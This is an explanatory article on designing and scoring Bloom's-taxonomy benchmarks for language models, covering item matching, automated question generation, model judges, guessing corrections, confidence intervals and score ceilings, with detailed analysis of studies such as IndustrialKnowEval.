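The numbers in each row show which models did better, but numbers from different rows cannot be compared, because a correlation of 0.47 is neither better nor worse than an accuracy of 54 per cent.

Some tasks also fit their levels poorly. Wang and colleagues put summarising under Apply, although the 2001 revision lists it under Understand. They describe the Analyze task as identifying hallucinations, but their measure counts hallucinations in the tested model's own output. A model could therefore score badly just because it lacked information about Atlassian's software.

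Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) also chose different materials for different levels in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, but reused some of them. They tested five small or inexpensive models, all now out of date: GPT-4o-Mini, GPT-5-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen-2.5 (7 billion). They ran every model except GPT-5-Mini at two temperature settings, which control how random the replies are.

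| Level | Material and task | Scoring | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 266 multiple-choice questions from websites and online courses | Share right at the first attempt | 0.70–0.89 |
| Understand | 39 course questions; finding the flaw in 100 insecure pieces of code | 1 to 5 | 3.68–4.90 |
| Apply | 15 course questions; explaining how an attacker could exploit the same code | 1 to 5 | 3.61–4.80 |
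| Analyze | 14 course questions; repairing the same code | 1 to 5 | 3.65–4.71 |
| Evaluate | Reports on the threats to 26 web applications | 0 to 100 | 47–93 |
| Create | 12 tasks from five projects in a graduate course | 0 to 10 for each project | 5.5–8.9 on average |

Siddiq and colleagues concluded that performance falls considerably at the higher levels. This is true of Llama-3.1, which scored below 50 out of 100 at Evaluate and about 6 out of 10 at Create. But GPT-5-Mini showed no such fall. It scored 93 out of 100 at Evaluate and 8.7 out of 10 at Create, compared with 84 and 88 per cent on the two sets of multiple-choice questions.

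They also calculated a "knowledge boundary" for each model, meaning the highest level at which it scored at least a chosen threshold on that level and every level below. GPT-5-Mini's boundary was Create at all three thresholds, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The measure can be unstable, because a model that misses the threshold at the lowest level has no boundary, however well it scores at higher levels. At the higher temperature, GPT-4o-Mini's boundary was Create with a threshold of 0.7, but it had no boundary with a threshold of 0.8.

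The Evaluate scores also reflect more than judgement. The rubric gives 30 points for identifying threats, 10 for an overview of the report, and 10 for rating how serious each threat is, which most clearly requires judgement. GPT-4o-Mini got about 28 points for identifying threats but only about 2 for the overview. The researchers also limited the other models' replies to 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 English words) but could not set this limit for GPT-5-Mini, which probably helped GPT-5-Mini most on the long reports.

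The 100 pieces of code allow a fairer comparison because the same material appears at three levels. When the researchers told the models that the code contained a flaw, the average scores over all models and temperatures hardly differed between levels, at 4.16 for Understand, 4.17 for Apply and 4.02 for Analyze. The rubrics still differed, and the boundary between Apply and Analyze is uncertain in this study. Its overview of the tasks lists repairing code under Apply, but the experiments count it as Analyze.

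### Five items from one passage

An author can hold the subject constant across all the levels by writing every item from the same source. Take this invented passage:

> An unusually bad year at a road junction is partly bad luck, so a better year usually follows even if nothing changes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. At the start of 2025 a town installed speed cameras at the ten junctions with the most crashes in 2024. Crashes there fell from 60 to 42. In a similar town without cameras, crashes at the ten worst junctions fell from 50 to 40.

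The model answers without the passage, because otherwise the Remember item would only require looking up a word. Each item therefore contains the facts needed to answer it, apart from the knowledge it tests.

| Level | Item | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | What do statisticians call the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by one closer to the average? | 1 point for "regression to the mean" or "regression toward the mean" |
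| Understand | The five pupils with the lowest marks in a test mostly do better in the next one, although nobody has helped them. Explain why. | 1 point for saying that bad luck contributed to the low marks and will probably not strike the same pupils again |
| Apply | In a town without cameras, crashes at the ten worst junctions fell from 50 to 40. The ten worst junctions in another town had 60 crashes. If these fall in the same proportion, how many will there be next year? | 1 point for 48 |
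| Analyze | Crashes at ten junctions fell after a town installed speed cameras. Which fact gives a reason to expect a fall even without cameras? A. The council chose the junctions with the most crashes the year before. B. The cameras cost £200,000. C. Most residents supported the cameras. D. The cameras are bright yellow. | 1 point for A |
| Evaluate | Crashes at a town's ten worst junctions fell from 60 to 42 after it installed cameras. In a similar town without cameras, they fell from 50 to 40. The first town's council concludes that its cameras prevented 18 crashes. Do the figures support this? Give a reason. | 1 point for "no"; 1 point for noting that crashes also fell in the town without cameras |

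The Evaluate rule gives no second point for a general remark such as "correlation is not causation", which would fit almost any claim of this kind. A good answer might add that 48 crashes would probably have happened without cameras, so the cameras may have prevented about six.

The Analyze item is meant to make the solver work out how the choice of junctions affects the next year's figures. However, speed cameras at accident black spots are a standard textbook illustration of regression to the mean. A model that has read this example many times may associate the phrase "the junctions with the most crashes" with it, choose A, and earn the point by recall alone.

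One way to detect this is to write a second version in which the familiar answer is wrong. For example, option A could become "The council drew the junctions by lot" and option B "Roadworks diverted a third of the traffic away from these junctions", which makes B correct. A model that has only memorized that the choice of junctions matters in this story will probably choose A again. Getting both versions right is better evidence of analysis, but not proof.

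The usual checks would probably miss the problem. Ma and colleagues trained a classifier to confirm each item's category, and it flagged 91 items as misclassified. Such a classifier can detect that a supposed reasoning question only asks for a date, but it can't detect what another model has memorized. Siddiq and colleagues reworded all their multiple-choice questions in case the originals were in the models' training data. Rewording helps if a model has memorized the exact text, but a reworded camera question would still have the same familiar answer.

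### An automated pipeline

Writing several versions of every item by hand takes a long time, so some researchers have models write the items. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, built a pipeline that produces multiple-choice questions from textbooks. It uses two of the strongest models available in early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro to design the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 to verify them.

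1. An expert chooses textbooks that cover the subject. The chapters become a list of skills to test, and the researchers remove the exercises so that the designer does not copy them.
2. The designer summarises each chapter as a set of definitions, rules, procedures and caveats, with a graph of which ideas depend on which.
3. The designer receives a Bloom level and a difficulty, with a definition of the level. It then writes the solution before the question. The solution is a graph in which each step applies an idea from the chapter to earlier results, and the instructions require at least four to six connected steps.
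4. The designer turns the solution into a question with five options. The wrong options should correspond to plausible mistakes, such as leaving out a step, and the last option is always "None of the above".
5. The verifier checks that every step of the solution is valid and that exactly one option matches the result. The designer adds missing information, cuts unnecessary words and removes phrases such as "according to the chapter".
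6. The verifier decides whether to accept the finished item. It has to reject an item that a solver could answer without the kind of thinking the level requires. The designer can repair a rejected item up to three times, after which the pipeline discards it.
7. A program removes items that are too similar to others from the same chapter.

Islam and colleagues wrote the solution first for two reasons. When they had simply asked the designer for a question, the result often had little to do with the chapter. It is also easier for the verifier to check a chain of steps than to solve a hard problem from scratch.

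The pipeline turned 2,080 candidates into 1,854 items on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance, at a cost of about $515. Experts solved a random sample and found that the answer key was wrong for 3 of 100 machine learning items and none of 102 finance items, which is a good result for questions this complex. Create items passed 80 per cent of the verifier's final checks, compared with 96 to 98 per cent for the other levels.

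There is less evidence that the questions match their assigned levels. The experts checked correctness, difficulty, clarity, relevance and duplication, but their listed checks do not include the Bloom level. Only the two models judged whether an Evaluate item required evaluation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the designer, also took the finished test. It scored between 98 and 100 per cent at every level in machine learning, while GPT-5.4 scored between 84 and 91 per cent. Some of that lead may come from Gemini having written the questions.

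### When difficulty depends on the level

The pipeline allows only certain combinations of level and difficulty, which Islam and colleagues chose with the help of GPT-5.2. Items at the Remember level must be easy, and Understand items can be easy or medium. Apply items can have any difficulty, but Analyze, Evaluate and Create items must be medium or hard.

Level and difficulty are less closely related than these rules imply. Recall can be very hard, as Atlassian's acronyms show, and evaluation can be easy. Most children could answer this evaluation question, which requires checking a claim against a standard: "A shop reduces a coat from £40 to £30 and advertises it as half price. Is the advertisement accurate?"

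Tying difficulty to level can also make a model's scores fall at higher levels even when the kind of thinking required makes no difference to its accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of easy items right, 70 per cent of medium items and 50 per cent of hard items, whatever their level. If the permitted difficulties are equally common at each level, it will score 90 per cent at Remember, 80 at Understand, 70 at Apply and 60 at Analyze, Evaluate and Create.

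Islam and colleagues avoided this problem in the final benchmark, though for another reason. In early trials most easy and medium items were simple, for example recalling a definition, and did little to separate the models. They therefore kept only hard items at Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create. The averages for the 12 models they tested do not fall steadily from Apply to Create:

| Subject | Apply | Analyze | Evaluate | Create |
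|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 64% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| Personal finance | 52% | 60% | 65% | 57% |
| Corporate finance | 56% | 59% | 67% | 59% |

Apply has the lowest average in all three subjects, but this does not show that applying a method is harder for models than judging one. The designer was told to write hard items, but the experts found that they ranged from easy to hard, so the Evaluate items may happen to be easier than the Apply items.

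Dropping Remember and Understand also makes mistakes harder to explain. If a model fails an Analyze item on bond prices, the cause may be poor analysis or a gap in basic knowledge, such as what a bond's yield is. An easy Remember item on the same chapter would help distinguish the two, even if it didn't help rank the models.

A better design would include easy, medium and hard items at every level, so that researchers could compare levels at the same difficulty. They would need to measure difficulty without using the scores of the models they want to compare. If they selected items that half the models got right, every level would average about 50 per cent, which would hide any real difference between levels. The success rate of human test-takers would be a better measure. The number of steps in the solution might also work, and the pipeline already records them. Islam and colleagues noted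 that larger solution graphs make harder problems, but did not explore this much because the items were already hard enough for their purpose.

### Scoring Evaluate and Create

The Evaluate item about the speed cameras has a correct verdict, but people can word their reasons for it differently. A Create item, such as designing a road safety campaign, has many good answers and no complete list of them. Authors have dealt with this in four main ways.

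Multiple choice is the easiest format to score. Islam and colleagues used it at all four of their levels because scoring is consistent and nobody has to judge the quality of open answers. They used a small Gemini model to compare the replies with the answer key, but this is much easier than grading an essay. For Evaluate, the main drawback is that the options may give the tested model a reason it would not have produced on its own. The drawback is greater for Create, because choosing among finished designs is an Evaluate task.

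Some Create items can keep more of the original task if the options describe a result of the design instead of the design itself. For instance, a solver might have to plan the cheapest bus route that serves eight villages and then choose its cost from five numbers. The options include no finished routes to compare, so the solver has to construct one. But this works only for problems with one best result, and few design problems outside mathematics and engineering have one.

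A second approach is to have the model answer in fixed fields. In the tax-planning task of Hu and colleagues, the model has to state the main idea of the plan and give the deductible amount and the tax due before and after the change. In their example, a company postpones some repairs so that they no longer count as a major overhaul, which lets it deduct the whole cost at once. The deduction rises from 68 to 3,100 and the tax falls from 1,483 to 725. A program checks how similar the main idea is in meaning to a reference text and whether the numbers match exactly.

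Anyone can repeat this procedure and get a detailed score. If a model leaves out a field or adds unnecessary text, GPT-3.5 first puts the reply into the right form, so the model doesn't lose points for formatting. But the reference plan becomes the only fully correct answer, so a model that found a different legal plan with a larger saving would lose points for its numbers. The task measures how well a model finds the expected plan, which is only part of what a tax adviser does.

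Human graders can recognise a good answer that nobody expected, but they are slow and often disagree. In Siddiq and colleagues' study, two of the researchers used written rubrics to grade samples of the course and code answers from 1 to 5. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.41 for the course answers and 0.42 for the code answers, even though these questions were easier to grade than the projects at Create. If the kappa was unweighted, it may overstate the disagreement. The graders then agreed on how to apply the criteria before scoring the rest. A researcher who had taken the course graded the projects, and the one who had taught it resolved any discrepancies.

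Most large benchmarks use another model as the judge, because it can grade thousands of free-text answers for a few dollars. Wang and colleagues list several known weaknesses of such judges. They tend to be lenient, they are sensitive to the length and complexity of their instructions, and when they compare two answers they may favour one because of its position. Swapping the order of the answers helps with the last problem. The judge can also write its own answer first and use it as a reference, although this helps little if that answer is wrong.

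Using the same model in several roles also risks biasing the results. In the Atlassian benchmark, GPT-4o labelled most of the data, judged many of the answers and was one of the six models tested. It classified customer feedback most accurately, at 97 per cent against 90 per cent for the next best model. But it had also provided the labels that counted as correct, so part of its lead may come from agreeing with itself. When it judged texts at the Create level, however, it scored DeepSeek-R1 higher than itself, 0.97 against 0.91.

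The Create scores in EduEval are a stronger warning. A GPT model graded 50 lesson plans from each of 14 models, and every model's average fell between 84.6 and 90.4 out of 100. A Chinese version of Llama 2, the weakest model overall, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, although it averaged 39 over the whole benchmark and GPT-4o averaged 71. This would be surprising if the Create scores measured quality.

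The researchers then repeated the test with three examples in each prompt, and the scores for lesson plans fell to between 20.6 and 59.0. Ma and colleagues think the examples restricted the models' creativity. That may be part of the reason, but every model lost at least 28 points, so the examples may also have changed the format of the plans or the way the judge graded them. To find out, teachers could grade a sample of plans from both conditions without knowing which condition each plan came from.

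These methods work better together. For the road safety campaign, a program could check that the plan stays within its budget and that the dates do not overlap. A model could judge whether the plan suits its intended audience, and people could grade a random sample of the same plans to estimate how often the model is wrong.

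## Calculating level scores and the gaps between them

Once every answer has a mark, a level score is simple to calculate, but the difference between two level scores is harder to interpret.

### Averaging over items or over levels

A level score is the average score on the items at one level. If level j has nⱼ items, each worth up to 1 point, then

Sⱼ = (points earned at level j) / nⱼ

Level scores can be combined in two ways. The average over items gives every item the same weight, so large levels count for more. The average over levels gives each of the m levels the same weight:

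average over items = (Σ nⱼSⱼ) / (Σ nⱼ)

average over levels = (Σ Sⱼ) / m

Suppose model A is good at recall and model B is good at judgement. Their ranking then depends entirely on the mix of items:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Remember score | 90% | 60% |
| Evaluate score | 60% | 90% |
| Average over items, 50 Remember and 50 Evaluate | 75% | 75% |
| Average over items, 80 Remember and 20 Evaluate | 84% | 66% |
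| Average over items, 20 Remember and 80 Evaluate | 66% | 84% |
| Average over levels, any mix | 75% | 75% |

The average over levels does not depend on the mix of items across levels, but weighting the levels equally is also a choice. Equal weights suit a user who needs recall and judgement equally often. They also give a level with five items as much influence as one with five hundred, which can make the overall score very noisy.

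The choice affects how models rank. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, which it divides into four levels. Averaging over these levels instead of over items moved models by up to three places and lowered every model's score. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared four ways of choosing 1,000 test items from a large collection. Depending on the method, a model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.4 percentage points in English and 5.0 in Korean, enough to reverse the order of some pairs of models.

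### Correcting for guessing

A score of 60 per cent means less on true-or-false questions than on questions with five options. The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a share p of the items and guesses evenly among the k options on the rest. Its expected score is then p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives

corrected score = (score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

After correction for guessing, a score of 70 per cent becomes 60 per cent with four options and 40 per cent with two. A model that guesses every answer gets about 0. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, uses an equivalent rule that awards 1 point for a right answer and deducts 1/(k − 1) for a wrong one, where k is the number of options. If the number of options varies within a level, the correction can be applied to each item before averaging, as in *MuseBench* (2026), a test about the audiovisual arts.

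Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels*, applied the correction to a medical benchmark based on Bloom's taxonomy. Models answered ordinary multiple-choice questions at the lowest level, and some middle-level tasks turned the same questions into statements to judge true or false. On questions from one of the two source collections, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) scored 61 per cent at the lowest level and 41 per cent on the true-or-false statements after correction. These scores imply an uncorrected accuracy of about 71 per cent on both, so the gap appears only after the correction.

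The correction is accurate only if a model that cannot identify the right answer picks at random from all the options. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, and picks at random between the other two, will on average get half the questions right. Its corrected score will then be 33 per cent, even though it could not identify the right answer to any question.

### How uncertain a level score is

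Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. A different sample would give a somewhat different score. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

SE = √(S(1 − S)/n)

The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Splitting a benchmark into levels makes n smaller and the interval wider. The table shows this for a model that gets 80 per cent of the items right:

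| Items at the level | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55–105% | 49–94% |
| 20 | 62–98% | 58–92% |
| 100 | 72–88% | 71–87% |
| 1,000 | 78–82% | 77–82% |

The usual formula is unreliable with few items. With ten, its interval can extend to 105 per cent, and if the model gets all ten right, the standard error is zero. In simulations with 100 items, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100 per cent, or a Bayesian equivalent. They also point out that a large benchmark can still give an unreliable score on a small part of it.

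Even these intervals can be too narrow if several items come from the same text, because a model that misunderstands the text may get all of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test.

A comparison between two models can be more precise when both answer the same items. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 items right and model B gets 70. If they answered different items, the 95 per cent interval for the 10-point difference would be plus or minus 12 points, so B might be the better model. If they answered the same items, the interval also depends on how often their results differed. Suppose only A was right on 14 items, only B was right on 4, and both were right or both wrong on the other 82. The interval is then plus or minus 8 points, and A is probably better.

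In general, the squared standard error of the difference is

SE²(A − B) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2 × covariance

The covariance term is positive if the models tend to get the same items wrong. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how this affects comparisons on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. A typical pair of models would need to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the comparison ignored the pairing, and by 8 points if it used the pairing. Having each model answer every problem many times and averaging the results reduced the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

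A comparison between two levels usually lacks this advantage. If one model scores 80 per cent on 100 Remember items and 70 per cent on 100 Evaluate items, the interval for the difference is again plus or minus 12 points. More items would narrow the interval, but they would not correct the bias if the author happened to write obscure Remember items and easy Evaluate items.

Comparing the gaps of two models is safer because if the Evaluate items are unusually easy, both models score higher on them, and much of the effect cancels out.

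### What else differs between levels

The most obvious difference between levels is often answer format, since many benchmarks use multiple choice at the lower levels and free text at the top. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave six models the same questions about one day's news in both formats. They got 87 per cent right with five options and 70 to 71 per cent without. Guessing explains only a small part of this gap, because the multiple-choice score is still 84 per cent after correcting for it. Options also help a model whose own answer is close to the correct one. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), models often calculated a wrong value and then chose the nearest option. Their accuracy fell by 12 to 39 points when they had to supply the number.

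*ClinEdge* (2026), a test on difficult medical cases, suggests that switching from multiple choice to free text does not lower every model's score by the same amount. Seven models answered six clinical questions in both formats, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed with the format. In ten cases the model passed only in free text, and in six only in multiple choice. With so few questions, it is uncertain which format gives higher scores, but no single adjustment could have corrected all 16 verdicts. Even within one format, the way a program extracts a model's choice from its reply can affect the score.

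The scoring rule can matter as much as the format. At the top level of Zhou and colleagues' medical benchmark, a model orders tests for a patient and then gives a diagnosis. A correct diagnosis earns credit equal to the share of relevant tests that the model ordered. DeepSeek-V3 scored 19 per cent by this rule, against 42 per cent at the middle level. Its diagnoses were right 54 per cent of the time, so a rule that ignored the tests would have put the top level above the middle one. It is reasonable to measure whether a model orders the right tests, but the size of the gap between levels depends on how much weight the rule gives to them.

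The subject and the rarity of the facts can also differ between levels, as with Atlassian's internal acronyms. Longer questions leave more room for misreading, and longer reference answers contain more points that a model can miss. If another model judges the answers at only one level, its leniency or strictness affects only that level's score.

### Writing matched items from one source

Writing the items for every level from one source, as in the example about speed cameras, removes some of these differences. *AdEval* (2025) gives a model a text and the main knowledge points in it, and has the model write six multiple-choice questions, one for each of Bloom's levels. Every level then covers the same subjects in the same format.

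*Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* goes further by using the same scenario at several levels. Its pipeline turned each of 5,000 scenarios about diet and 5,000 about teaching into four multiple-choice questions, one each for Remember, Understand, Apply and Analyze. Each level has one fixed question, and the options change with the scenario. This controls the subject and format well, but the questions may not test the levels they are assigned to. The Remember question asks which practice a scenario violates. If the scenario is new to the model, answering requires classifying it, which belongs to Understand.

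Zhou and colleagues matched subjects more loosely. They listed the diseases mentioned in their lower-level questions, looked for hospital records with the same diagnoses, and found 2,176 suitable records covering 42 diseases. The top level therefore deals with diseases from the lower levels, but the lower levels also cover much other medical knowledge.

Questions matched by source can still differ in format. If the Remember question has four options and the Create question asks for a plan, their scores measure different kinds of response. The questions can also depend on facts of very different rarity, such as a well-known definition and a measurement that appears nowhere else.

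### IndustrialKnowEval

The largest test of these problems so far is a November 2026 benchmark of engineering knowledge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialKnowEval*, collected 12,151 texts from papers, textbooks and technical standards in seven industries, including aerospace, metallurgy and electric power. (This is neither the Wang who tested models on Atlassian's tasks nor the one who studied HumanEval.) Qwen-Plus, a model from Alibaba, wrote one question per level from each text:

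| Level | Answer format | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | One correct option out of four | Right or wrong |
| Comprehension | One correct option out of four | Right or wrong |
| Reasoning | Two or more correct options out of four | Right only if the model picks exactly the correct set |
| Engineering Application | Free text | 1 to 10 from a model judge, divided by 10 |

This produced 48,604 questions. Automatic checks removed 3,100, and human reviewers removed another 2,222. Of these, 745 were impossible to answer without the source, such as a question about the efficiency measured in one experiment. The final benchmark has 43,282 questions, with between 10,488 and 10,945 at each level, so sampling error is small. Because the levels are nearly the same size, averaging over items or over levels gives almost the same result.

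The four questions about each text are only loosely matched across levels, because Qwen-Plus was instructed to test a different piece of knowledge in each one.

Wang and colleagues also checked for contamination. They searched about 189,000 free-text answers for sequences of five English words or eight Chinese characters that also occurred in the source text but not in the question. On average, 0.09 per cent of an answer's sequences matched, compared with 9.6 per cent for the reference answers. Only 100 answers reached 10 per cent. This is good evidence that the models rarely reproduced the sources word for word, but they could still have been trained on the same conclusions and paraphrased them. The check also covered only the top level, because answers at the other levels were letters such as "B", with no text to compare.

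They tested 18 models, with the reasoning mode off or at its lowest setting where a model had one. The table shows four of them:

| Model | Memory | Comprehension | Reasoning | Engineering Application | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 0.897 | 0.929 | 0.726 | 0.762 | 0.186 |
| GPT-5 | 0.781 | 0.853 | 0.604 | 0.843 | 0.113 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.694 | 0.783 | 0.474 | 0.538 | 0.319 |
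| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.487 | 0.539 | 0.411 | 0.413 | 0.196 |
| Average of 18 models | 0.704 | 0.779 | 0.507 | 0.686 | 0.197 |

Comprehension has the highest average and Reasoning the lowest, so the averages do not fall steadily from Memory to Engineering Application. Wang and colleagues decline to rank the levels by difficulty, because the difficulty of a question depends on the knowledge it tests. For example, Memory questions that ask for a specific number were harder than many questions at other levels. One asked which pH suits a method of treating wastewater, and GPT-5 chose pH 4 instead of the correct pH 8.

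Their instructions to Qwen-Plus were less neutral, describing Memory questions as "very simple factual recall" for an apprentice or hobbyist and Engineering Application questions as "upper-intermediate" ones for a senior engineer. The instructions therefore called for rising difficulty, but the scores did not follow that pattern.

### Holding the format fixed

The scoring rule partly explains the low Reasoning score. One question asks which factors are key threats to safety in underground mines. The correct answer is A, B and C. GPT-5 chose A and B and scored 0. Under a rule that gives partial credit (an F1 score for the chosen options), it would have scored 0.8. Scoring all Reasoning answers this way raises the average from 0.51 to 0.85 and puts Reasoning above Comprehension for 17 of the 18 models.

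To separate the effect of question format from the effect of level, Wang and colleagues built two smaller sets with 350 questions per level. They tested 12 models on a set where every question had a single correct option, and 10 models on a set where every question required a free-text answer. Experts checked whether the converted questions still tested the same knowledge at the same level.

| Format and scoring | Memory | Comprehension | Reasoning | Engineering Application |
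|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single correct option | 0.740 | 0.805 | 0.695 | 0.989 and 0.974 (two models only) |
| Free text, partial credit, judged by Qwen-Plus | 0.482 | 0.561 | 0.522 | 0.715 |
| Free text, partial credit, judged by GPT-6-sol | 0.520 | 0.572 | 0.525 | 0.553 |
| Free text, all or nothing, judged by Qwen-Plus | 0.219 | 0.140 | 0.059 | 0.180 (one model only) |

The rank of Engineering Application depends heavily on the question format and the judge. When given answer options, the two models tested got almost everything right, probably because the correct answer was much easier to recognise than to write. With free-text answers, most of Engineering Application's lead disappeared when GPT-6-sol was the judge. Memory scored below Comprehension when answers could earn partial credit, but above it when they had to cover every point in the reference.

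The gap between Comprehension and Reasoning was more consistent, with Reasoning scoring lower in 51 of 52 comparisons across models, formats and scoring rules. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the need to combine several pieces of knowledge. That is plausible, but their Reasoning questions also require more separate decisions. Even in the version with one correct option, the model has to judge four statements to find the correct set. If it judged each one correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four right only 66 per cent of the time. Comprehension questions with four statements to judge would show how much of the gap comes from these extra decisions.

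### Checking the judge

Qwen-Plus marked the free-text answers in the main benchmark. To check its marks, Wang and colleagues had GPT-6-sol and a newer Qwen model mark all the answers again. Both gave marks about 0.14 lower on average, but the three judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order.

Three experts also marked the same 50 answers without seeing which model had written them, and agreed closely with one another. On average, Qwen-Plus gave scores 0.09 higher than the experts did, GPT-6-sol 0.06 lower, and the newer Qwen model 0.02 lower. GPT-6-sol ranked the answers most like the experts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.76 for the other two.

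GPT-6-sol was also one of the tested models. Compared with Qwen-Plus's scores, its scores favoured its own answers over those of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 by 0.20. GPT-6-sol may be biased towards its own style, or Qwen-Plus may score it too low. The expert sample is too small to show which, because its 50 answers from 18 models average fewer than three per model.

### A small gap can hide a weak model

Wang and colleagues summarise each profile in one number, the Industrial Cognitive Capability Gap:

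gap = 1 − (average of Reasoning and Engineering Application) / (average of Memory and Comprehension)

A gap of 0 means a model does equally well on both pairs of levels. A gap of 0.2 means its score on the second pair is a fifth lower than its score on the first. A negative gap means it does better on the second pair.

GPT-6-sol averages (0.897 + 0.929)/2 = 0.913 on the first pair and (0.726 + 0.762)/2 = 0.744 on the second. Its gap is 1 − 0.744/0.913, or 0.185. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, averages 0.513 and 0.412, which gives a gap of 0.197. (The published values differ slightly because they are averages over the seven industries.)

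By this measure the two models are almost equally balanced, although GPT-6-sol gets 91 per cent of the Memory and Comprehension questions right and Llama-3.1-8B only 51 per cent. The ratio does not reflect overall performance, so a model that is weak at everything can have a small gap. The gap can even grow when a model improves, because if it learns more facts and its reasoning stays the same, only the denominator rises.

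Guessing makes the comparison still less informative. Random choice earns 25 per cent at Memory and Comprehension, but about 9 per cent at Reasoning if the guesser picks evenly among the 11 possible sets of two or more options. At Engineering Application, even the worst answer gets 0.1. Correcting for these floors leaves GPT-6-sol's gap at about 0.19, but reduces Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.20 to almost zero. Llama's corrected scores are about 0.35 on both pairs of levels, as expected of a uniformly weak model.

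Some evidence suggests that Llama-3.1-8B guesses a lot. When Wang and colleagues asked four models the same Reasoning questions five times, Llama-3.1-8B was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 44 per cent of them, compared with 89 per cent for GPT-5.

The ranking by gap also depends on which model judges the free-text answers. GPT-5 has the smallest gap when either Qwen model is the judge, and GPT-6-sol has the smallest when it is the judge itself. Wang and colleagues therefore report the gap alongside the absolute scores and draw no conclusions from small differences in rank.

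### When one model writes every question

Qwen-Plus wrote all the questions and reference answers, marked the free-text answers in the main benchmark and was one of the 18 tested models. These overlapping roles could favour it, as with GPT-4o in the Atlassian benchmark. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that benchmarks written by a model systematically favoured that model. In its main task, translation, each model wrote the test texts, judged the results and ranked itself first. However, *Silencer* (2025), which measured the same bias, found that some models scored lower than expected on benchmarks written by models.

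Wang and colleagues tested whether Qwen-Plus's questions favoured Qwen models by having Claude Opus 5.5 write 300 new questions from 100 of the same texts. The two Qwen models among the 12 tested scored 0.022 lower on Qwen-Plus's questions than on Claude's, while the other ten scored 0.005 higher. These results show no sign of favouritism, although a sample of this size could miss a small effect. The models' rankings on the two sets had a correlation of 0.79, with a wide interval from 0.37 to 0.91, so the order of the middle models may depend on which model wrote the questions.

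The new questions covered only the first three levels. At Engineering Application, the writer also chooses which points a good answer must contain, and a model with habits similar to the writer's might include more of those points. A second set of free-text questions, with reference answers by human engineers, would test this.

Using a single writer can also affect the level scores without favouring any model. If Qwen-Plus tends to write wrong options that are easier to spot at Comprehension than at Memory, every model will appear better at Comprehension. The comparison with Claude does not address this, because the published results combine the three levels into one score per model. Separate level scores for each writer would show whether the gaps between levels remain when the writer changes.

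## Why scores reach a ceiling at the lower levels

When people say that language models have mastered the lower levels, they can mean that models score high on Remember and Understand items, or that these items no longer distinguish one model from another, which researchers call saturation. High scores do not prove saturation. For example, GPT-6-sol got 90 per cent of the Memory questions in IndustrialKnowEval right, but Llama-3.1-8B got only 49 per cent, so the questions distinguish these two models very well.

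Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated only if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the best models all score around 30 per cent, the benchmark has stagnated but is not saturated, and a new kind of model may well outscore the rest.

### The arithmetic of a ceiling

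When a model's score is near the top of the scale, doubling its odds of a right answer raises the score only slightly. The odds are the chance of getting the answer right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so a model that scores 60 per cent has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A model with twice those odds scores 75 per cent. But doubling the odds from 24 to 48 raises a score only from 96 to 98 per cent. Doubling the odds turns a score of S, written as a fraction, into 2S/(1 + S).

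The table shows what this does to a comparison between two models that each answer 200 items:

| Weaker model | Model with twice the odds | Difference | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75.0% | 15.0 points | 4.6 points | 3.2 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 points | 3.6 points | 2.5 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points | 2.6 points | 1.8 |
| 96% | 98.0% | 2.0 points | 1.7 points | 1.1 |
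| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points | 0.6 |

As scores approach 100 per cent, the standard error shrinks, but the difference between the models shrinks faster. At 96 and 98 per cent, the models make eight and four mistakes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in the first row becomes statistically significant with about 73 items per model, but the one in the fourth row requires nearly 600, which is more than many benchmarks have at a single level.

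Near the ceiling, two models are hard to tell apart even when they answer the same items. In the best case, the weaker model fails the same four items as the stronger one, plus four more. Only those four extra items distinguish the models, and if the models were equally able, all four would favour the same one by chance one time in eight.

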